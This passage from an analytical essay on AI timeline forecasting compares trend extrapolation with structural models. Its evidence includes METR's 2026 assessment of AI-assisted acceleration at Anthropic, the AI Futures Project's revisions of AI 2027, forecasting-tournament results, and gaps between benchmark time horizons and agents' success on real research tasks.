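Allowing for the flattening in the data lengthens the delays, so the week-long horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two. All these delays are relative to a seven-month doubling time and depend on one company's budget plans, which may change. The result is more useful for converting compute to horizons than for predicting dates, and the researchers released a web tool that lets users enter their own compute path.

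### Tasks that have no trend yet

Inputs can also change in kind, when developers adopt a new training method and AI systems start doing things they couldn't do before. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often better for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but that reasoning from first principles is much better for tasks it can't do at all.

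His examples are forecasts based on the AI of their day. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in advance, an assumption that deep learning soon disproved. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do, and his list did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. A trend line for the capabilities he listed, however good, would have missed most of what mattered in 2025.

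Erdil's alternative resembles Cotra's anchors. He assumes that the total computation needed to find algorithms as good as the brain's is somewhere between what the field has already used and 10^45 operations, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If the field has used 10^30 operations so far and adds three orders of magnitude by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% since the model might be wrong, then argues that the real figure should be higher because developers can compensate for worse algorithms with more compute.

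The criticism of extrapolation is convincing, but the 20% figure is much less so. It would fall to 10% if the upper limit were 10^60, and no data could show which limit is right. Theory offers a reason to expect surprises here, and perhaps some idea of which tasks will come first.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

In 2026 the inputs seem to have changed in the opposite direction from the slowdown scenario. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This is a judgment based on all the evidence they saw, whereas the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the ECI is a statistical estimate,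 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A date-only line fitted up to October 2025 would have missed about half of the following year's progress. The compute-only model would have missed it too, because METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Earlier in the year, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in ability with Claude Mythos might come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in compute. METR's finding is evidence against that explanation for Anthropic's acceleration as a whole.

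METR attributes the acceleration to AI-assisted research partly by elimination. Research usually gets harder as a field advances, so the team thought a large acceleration would be surprising unless some important input had grown a great deal. It had ruled out training compute, which left AI assistance as the obvious candidate. Staff described using AI heavily in their work, mostly as an assistant and seldom as an independent researcher. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and the shares add up, Anthropic would have been improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

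The employees' own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Such impressions can be unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

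Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals could fit with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose, for illustration, that compute and efficiency each used to grow threefold a year and contributed equally to the index. If compute growth hasn't changed, doubling the pace of progress requires efficiency to grow three times as fast on a log scale, or 27-fold a year. Twelve times as much labour would achieve that if the exponent on labour in the research equation were about 0.44. The 27-fold figure is a strong prediction, and someone with access to Anthropic's training records could check it.

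Few people have that access, and Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from the public report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive, and that helping other developers go faster would add to the risks that worry METR. Access might not settle the question either, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

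### How much depends on unreleased models

The size of the acceleration depends on which models are included. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it adds data from new models that Anthropic hasn't released. On the blog thezvi, Zvi grants that one can argue from public models alone for a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

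Adding unreleased models makes sense if the goal is to measure how fast research is moving, since companies may hold models back for reasons unrelated to capability. But the forecaster has to date every model the same way. If old models were dated by their release and the newest one by the end of its training, two months before its release, a year of progress would appear to take ten months, and this alone would raise the measured rate by a fifth.

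The choice of comparison matters even more. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Forecasters interested in the whole frontier should give the 1.4 estimate more attention than it has received.

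### More spending or better assistance

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. According to Naam's summary of their analysis in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and how much AI contributed remains open. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record was catching up.

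This contradicts METR less directly than it seems to. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, training data, staff and tests. If it spends more on AI agents, the two explanations, spending and AI assistance, overlap. When a researcher uses thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day, an economist can count the bill as spending and METR can count the result as AI assistance. To separate them, someone would have to compare how much research the same spending on agents buys with this year's models and with last year's.

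Each explanation implies a different pattern in a company's records:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| AI assistance | More progress per unit of experiment compute and per researcher, especially in teams that use agents most |
| Faster growth in other inputs | Spending on experiments, data or staff speeds up before progress does, with little change in progress per unit |
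| Catching up | Growth slows once the company's models match the best competitor's |
| Benchmarks that favour recent training | Little or no acceleration on tasks unlike those the company trained for |

The first two rows require monthly data on each input, going back to before October 2025. Comparing teams would help only if the teams that adopted agents early weren't already the fastest. A company could avoid that problem by randomly assigning research projects to the newest model or to one from a year ago, then comparing how much each project improves efficiency per unit of compute. The trial would have to cover whole projects, because faster coding may simply leave researchers waiting for experiments to finish.

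Another useful experiment would be to retrain a 2025 model with its original recipe and compare it with a model trained using a 2026 recipe and the same amount of compute. This would measure the gain in efficiency directly, and repeating it for several dates would show whether the gains had sped up. The experiment wouldn't show who or what found the improvements.

Comparing companies could provide evidence without requiring permission to run experiments. If AI assistance affects progress, two companies that increased spending at similar rates should progress at different rates when one uses AI much more in its research. Outsiders don't currently have full data on either company's inputs, so both Imas and Garicano's explanation and METR's remain possible. METR's team has seen far more evidence, but readers have to trust its interpretation.

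If extra spending caused most of the acceleration, progress should slow when budget growth slows, but if AI assistance caused it, better models could keep speeding up research even then. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

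Developers can also decide to change the inputs. AI companies voluntarily paused some of their work in 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Anyone making a forecast for 2028 is now assuming something about whether such a slowdown will happen, even if they don't mention it.

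The effect of a pause depends on what stops. Suppose developers halt training for six months but keep buying chips. Under the compute-only equation for the ECI, they return to the old trend as soon as they train a model on all their accumulated hardware. Under the mixed equation, if research on algorithms also stops, they lose 3.5 points (half a year at 7 points a year), or three months of progress at the old rate. If only public releases stop, research may continue at full speed while the public record shows no progress.

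A date-only model has trouble with all three cases. Its forecast doesn't change when a pause is announced in advance, and once the pause is in the data, the model fits the slower growth as part of the trend and extends it past the end of the pause. A forecaster can adjust the forecast by hand, but has to decide how much the pause slowed progress, which requires some theory of what drives progress.

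When future policy is uncertain, a forecaster can publish a separate forecast for each possible policy, along with the probability of that policy. When the date arrives, others can score the forecast whose conditions came true and, separately, the policy probabilities. The conditions have to be specific enough to score. "If no developer trains a model with more than 10^27 operations before 2028" is specific enough, provided someone can verify it, but "if the industry slows down" is too vague.

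Forecasts can also influence policy. If a forecast of dangerous progress persuades companies to slow down, a low capability score two years later doesn't show that the model behind the forecast was wrong. Lucas's point about expectations also applies here. Developers who expect a cap on training compute next year have a reason to start their largest runs this year, so progress could speed up shortly before the cap takes effect.

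## How published forecasts have turned out

Nobody can check forecast dates for transformative AI yet, but the underlying assumptions about spending, algorithms and benchmark scores are easier to check. A forecast can fail because it omits an important variable or uses wrong values for the ones it includes. Even an accurate forecast can mislead if it predicts something other than what people wanted to know.

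### Biological anchors and algorithmic progress

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra forecast that transformative AI would arrive around 2050, which most AI forecasters now think is too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the error using a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's model with trends measured by Epoch AI. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's model.

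Cotra and Davidson came close on companies' willingness to spend and on the falling price of computation, so they more or less predicted the data-centre boom. They made a larger error on algorithmic efficiency, which they assumed would grow by about 30% a year, while Epoch estimates that it tripled each year. They also made a smaller error by ignoring that training runs were getting longer. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

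In Davidson's model, AI needs about a million times more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them. If compute grows by a factor of g_C each year and efficiency by a factor of g_A, that takes

ln(1,000,000)/ln(g_C × g_A) years.

The table corrects the two growth rates one at a time. The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.

| Assumptions | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years needed |
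|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 5.8 |

With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold cuts the wait from about nine years to about six.

Cotra took her figure mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months, which is equivalent to efficiency growth of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, and because a transformative system might need progress on several separate problems. Her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error on a log scale, and the choice of AlexNet accounts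 for the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones.

She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, blamed this overconfidence on her use of single values for inputs like algorithmic efficiency. If she had allowed efficiency to grow anywhere from 1.1-fold to threefold a year, the million-fold increase would have taken between 6.5 and 12.4 years at her rate of compute growth.

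One bad parameter doesn't seem to explain the whole error, though. The LessWrong post *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be Crox's original, gives different totals, with 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's interactive model and about 12-fold in Epoch's data. Under the settings it lists, physical compute in the model grew about 1.9-fold a year, plus slow gains from better hardware, while Epoch found four- to fivefold growth. On these figures, Davidson was nearly as far off on compute as on algorithms.

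In the LessWrong post, Epoch's numbers alone move Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, not to 2030 as Astral Codex Ten suggests. The rest of the change comes from a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This judgement, which the post concedes is hard to ground empirically, lowers the compute requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. Both changes together give late 2028, and an average over slower and faster scenarios gives 2030.

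The updated model predicted that AI assistance would barely speed up progress in 2026 and 2027, and that the big acceleration would come in 2028. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. If that finding is correct, it contradicts the model's prediction.

So the choice of variables has held up well, but the parameter values haven't. Even the "actual" threefold rate is an estimate, and using the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues inferred from the ECI would reduce the figure in the last row of the table to 4.5 years. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* thinks it was a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats. But others could find the error because Cotra had listed each input separately and said which ones she trusted least.

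### AI 2027 and the pace of 2025

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress on the quantities it had predicted for 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The forecasters later revised that figure upward. At 65%, a milestone two years away in the scenario would take just over three years.

Others had noticed the shortfall months before. When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. A graph from *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of the year. The scenario also predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, roughly half the predicted gain. tdko considered the GPT-5 result strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential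 curve.

That verdict now looks premature. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the graph projected, although METR had switched to new tasks in the meantime. SWE-bench scores passed 87% in mid-April 2026, so the forecast date for reaching 85% was at most seven and a half months too early.

A forecast's measured accuracy also depends on which version is assessed. Lifland had already conceded that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's typical results. The model's superexponential formula gives a time horizon of about 80 minutes by the end of 2025, a third of what the graph showed, when it starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025 and excludes any research speed-up.

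The most clearly wrong parameter was the assumed speed-up that AI tools would give researchers in the early years. Part of the error came from a bug discovered as a result of titotal's critique, and the forecasters have since changed their minds about the speed-up twice.

### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that research would speed up less before full automation. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved the dates earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed them only slightly but added new ways of estimating them. After METR's report on Anthropic came out, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland,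 Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates much earlier.

| Published | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation three to five years later than in the *AI 2027* model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
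| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

The rows mix two milestones, the later of which is the Superhuman AI Researcher. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median for this later milestone was around 2030 before it moved to 2027.

The November forecast depends heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a roughly twofold acceleration. The forecasters calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's range for the acceleration is 1.3-fold to threefold. If AI's share is 80% throughout that range, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.24-fold to 2.6-fold, and at the low end the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubt that any would change the broad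 conclusion.

When a forecast moves three years later and then most of the way back, the forecasters may be learning from new evidence, or their model may be flexible enough to fit any outcome. Some revision is healthy, since an unlikely event should change a forecaster's mind a good deal. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that occurred.

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that AI research is about to take off. The observed acceleration has a 25% chance of happening if it is and a 0.3% chance if it isn't, which makes its overall probability 4%. Seeing the acceleration then raises the probability of a take-off from 15% to 94%, or to about 70% if the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the measurement is wrong and uninformative. The size of the November revision therefore doesn't prove that it was an overreaction,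 but how large the revision should be depends on how much trust METR's estimate deserves.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a more general test in 2021. For someone who updates correctly, the expected sum of squared changes in a probability p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 20% and back to 50% has made squared changes totaling 0.18 but is as uncertain as before. One such swing can be bad luck, but a long series of them suggests that the forecaster is reacting to noise. The test requires probabilities for the same event in every update, but the project's published summaries switch between medians and probabilities, and between milestones.

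There are signs that the forecasters are learning. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on LessWrong, they said in advance that an obviously superexponential trend in METR's data would shorten their timelines a lot. In August they acknowledged that their time-horizon method had huge weaknesses and added an estimate based on "uplift", the factor u by which AI speeds up engineers. They estimate how quickly u − 1 doubles and extrapolate until u reaches the level an Automated Coder would provide. The model therefore included a measure of AI assistance three months before METR's evidence arrived.

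There is also a strong case that forecasters have too much freedom. When they can change the parameters, the requirement and the estimation method between updates, the resulting date mostly reflects their current opinion. In April, Kokotajlo's version reportedly cut the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three working years to one, though no observation had settled the matter. With a one-hour starting horizon and d at 0.92, this change lowers the required growth in effective compute only from 8.1τ to 7.5τ, so it probably explains little of the shift in dates. A commenter on titotal's critique noted that d was still crucial in the December 2025 version.

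Zvi instead complains that many forecasters updated too late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5-fold. In Zvi's view, the evidence was already public, and people waited for METR before believing it. Waiting for outside confirmation of a company's claims about itself seems reasonable to me, but Anthropic's redactions kept much of that confirmation from the public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that the debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. Several forecasters moved their dates because of the same report, so their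 agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

The project could score its old versions unchanged to test whether its revisions reflect learning or just the model's flexibility. Its website has a dated copy of Kokotajlo's August settings, so anyone can check next year whether those settings predicted horizons and uplift better than the December 2025 ones did.

### What panels of forecasters expected

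Forecasts based on judgement have mostly erred in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier questions) spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compared the participants' answers with the inputs of Epoch's Direct Approach model.

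| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.6- to 4.5-fold |

The growth ranges are not strictly comparable. Epoch's are 80% intervals, while the XPT's run from the median forecaster's 5th percentile to the median forecaster's 95th. The XPT's spending rates also cover the whole period from 2024 to 2050. Epoch could also use research published after the tournament closed in October 2022.

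Even with these allowances, the spending forecasts were much too low. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. That is 11 times the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. The same post puts spending growth at about 2.5-fold a year.

The forecasters' written reasons were sensible at the time. Training costs seemed to have stayed near $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and DeepMind's scaling law suggested that developers would run out of text before they could make models much larger. One team wondered whether the earlier spending had been researchers showing off. A minority expected the rapid scaling in Cotra's report to continue. Cotra's structural model forecast spending better than the panels did, probably because it started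 from how much companies could afford if AI was very valuable to them, while most forecasters started from recent projects.

The low forecasts for algorithms should be judged less harshly because the question was a poor target. It was about efficiency on ImageNet image classification, the kind of test that had misled Cotra. Forecasters could have answered it well and still been wrong about language models.

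When Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' figures into Epoch's model, the median year for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' figures moved it to 2052. The forecasts of spending growth made the biggest difference. Yet when the tournament asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, superforecasters gave it about a 4% chance, compared with 53% from the model using their inputs, and experts gave it 16%, compared with 65%. Both groups evidently rejected some other part of the model, perhaps its compute requirement or the idea that enough compute leads to a transformed economy.

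The institute's expert panel in 2026 was again too cautious. By May, METR's measured 80% horizon had nearly reached the panel's median forecast for the end of the year. If the horizon doubled every four months for the remaining seven months, it would end the year at more than three times that level. Even at METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would double. The median can now be right only if progress almost stops or METR's new tasks lower the measurement.

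### Benchmark horizons and real research tasks

Naam accepts that some forecasts of METR's measure were extremely accurate but argues that the measure is a poor guide to how well AI models do the work inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

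For the benchmark side of the comparison, he uses the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. This gives a horizon of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and one of roughly six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

If the gap stayed constant, predictions about real work would be delayed by only about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which lengthened much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied.

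The lower half of the table below gives a rough check based on OpenAI's own figures. It shows the results of fitting a METR-style success curve through the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
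| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figure is weakly supported because it relies on only two success rates and requires extending the curve down to tasks much shorter than two hours. Still, the result is consistent with Naam's finding of slow growth at 80%, and it suggests that he would have found a much smaller slowdown at 50%.

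One explanation for the difference is that an agent's success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing code for inference systems. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives success rates of 72% for technical questions and 29% for building training environments. If agents fail at some kinds of work even when the task is short, their overall success rate falls below 80% at very short task lengths, even if they do well on everything else.

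iXBT also reports that frontier progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14. By the five-point rule, seven months at that pace should have raised the 80% horizon almost fourfold. The rough calculation above gives a rise of less than a third. The conversion from ECI to time horizon may work well for METR's tasks, but it seems to fail for this company's research.

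These data also have problems. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. The success rates understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to pick suitable tasks. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports. Google has published figures for only one period, which is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

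The main reply to Naam is that METR's task times describe a skilled generalist who is new to the problem, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR lists as ten hours could therefore take an OpenAI researcher one hour. Naam knows this and answers that his gaps are larger than tenfold. But dividing them by ten leaves factors of only 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to eight months of progress at four months per doubling. He also grants that METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters had warned that benchmark times could differ from times in real work. Because their forecasts were of METR's measure, they can be right even if his numbers are too.

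Other critics had made parts of Naam's argument before companies published any data. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argued that demanding higher reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold, and that METR's tasks are mostly closed-ended and need no outside context. It also said the pay scheme encouraged the people METR timed to guess quickly or give up early, whereas Witkin worried that they worked slowly. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that real tasks often depend on other people, change partway through, and end without agreement on whether the work was good. In May 2026 Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

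An 80% horizon of 16 minutes can also mislead by understating how useful an agent is. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that, according to OpenAI's September report, a person had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. But an agent that needs help once may still have saved most of a day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers polled preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. Forecasters who care about the speed of AI research need to predict how much faster whole projects finish, and neither METR's horizon nor Naam's measures that.

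### Two forecasts of the same quantity

Almost none of these cases show whether structural or reduced-form models forecast better. Cotra and Davidson predicted when AI would become transformative, the XPT panels predicted spending, and Ge and colleagues predicted METR's 50% horizon using an S-curve based only on date. METR soon measured models above that curve's ceiling. A fair comparison needs both kinds of model to predict the same quantity over the same period.

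The 80% time horizon comes closest. In the table below, every forecast starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the date used for Claude Mythos Preview is March 2026.

| Forecast | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month doubling time | 26 minutes | 54 minutes |
| *AI 2027* superexponential formula | 35 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
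| Steady four-month doubling time | 38 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Measured by METR | 25 minutes | About 4 hours |

METR's line was almost exactly right for GPT-5 and more than two doublings too low for Mythos Preview. The *AI 2027* formula was half a doubling too high in August and less than one doubling too low in March. METR's line was therefore more accurate in August and the formula was more accurate seven months later, though METR's change of tasks may explain some of that reversal. On the 50% horizon, METR's line was already too low in 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each arrived one to three months earlier than the line predicted.

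A constant four-month doubling time would have forecast just as well as the *AI 2027* formula, so the formula's success is no evidence that doublings get easier. Without the research speed-up, the formula is also just a curve that depends only on the date. The comparison is therefore between a slow curve and a fast one, and it doesn't test causal equations.

Two SWE-bench forecasts also missed narrowly. The date-only forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was about three months early, and *AI 2027* was up to seven and a half months early. However, the 85% figure in *AI 2027* was its writers' judgement, not an output of their timelines model.

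*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares a structural forecast of time horizon with a trend extrapolation, but the two hardly differ until compute growth slows around 2028. If models did reach a week-long horizon in November 2026 and the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, it will pass one month in mid-2027. That would be earlier than both forecasts predict and before the slowdown that was expected to make them diverge.
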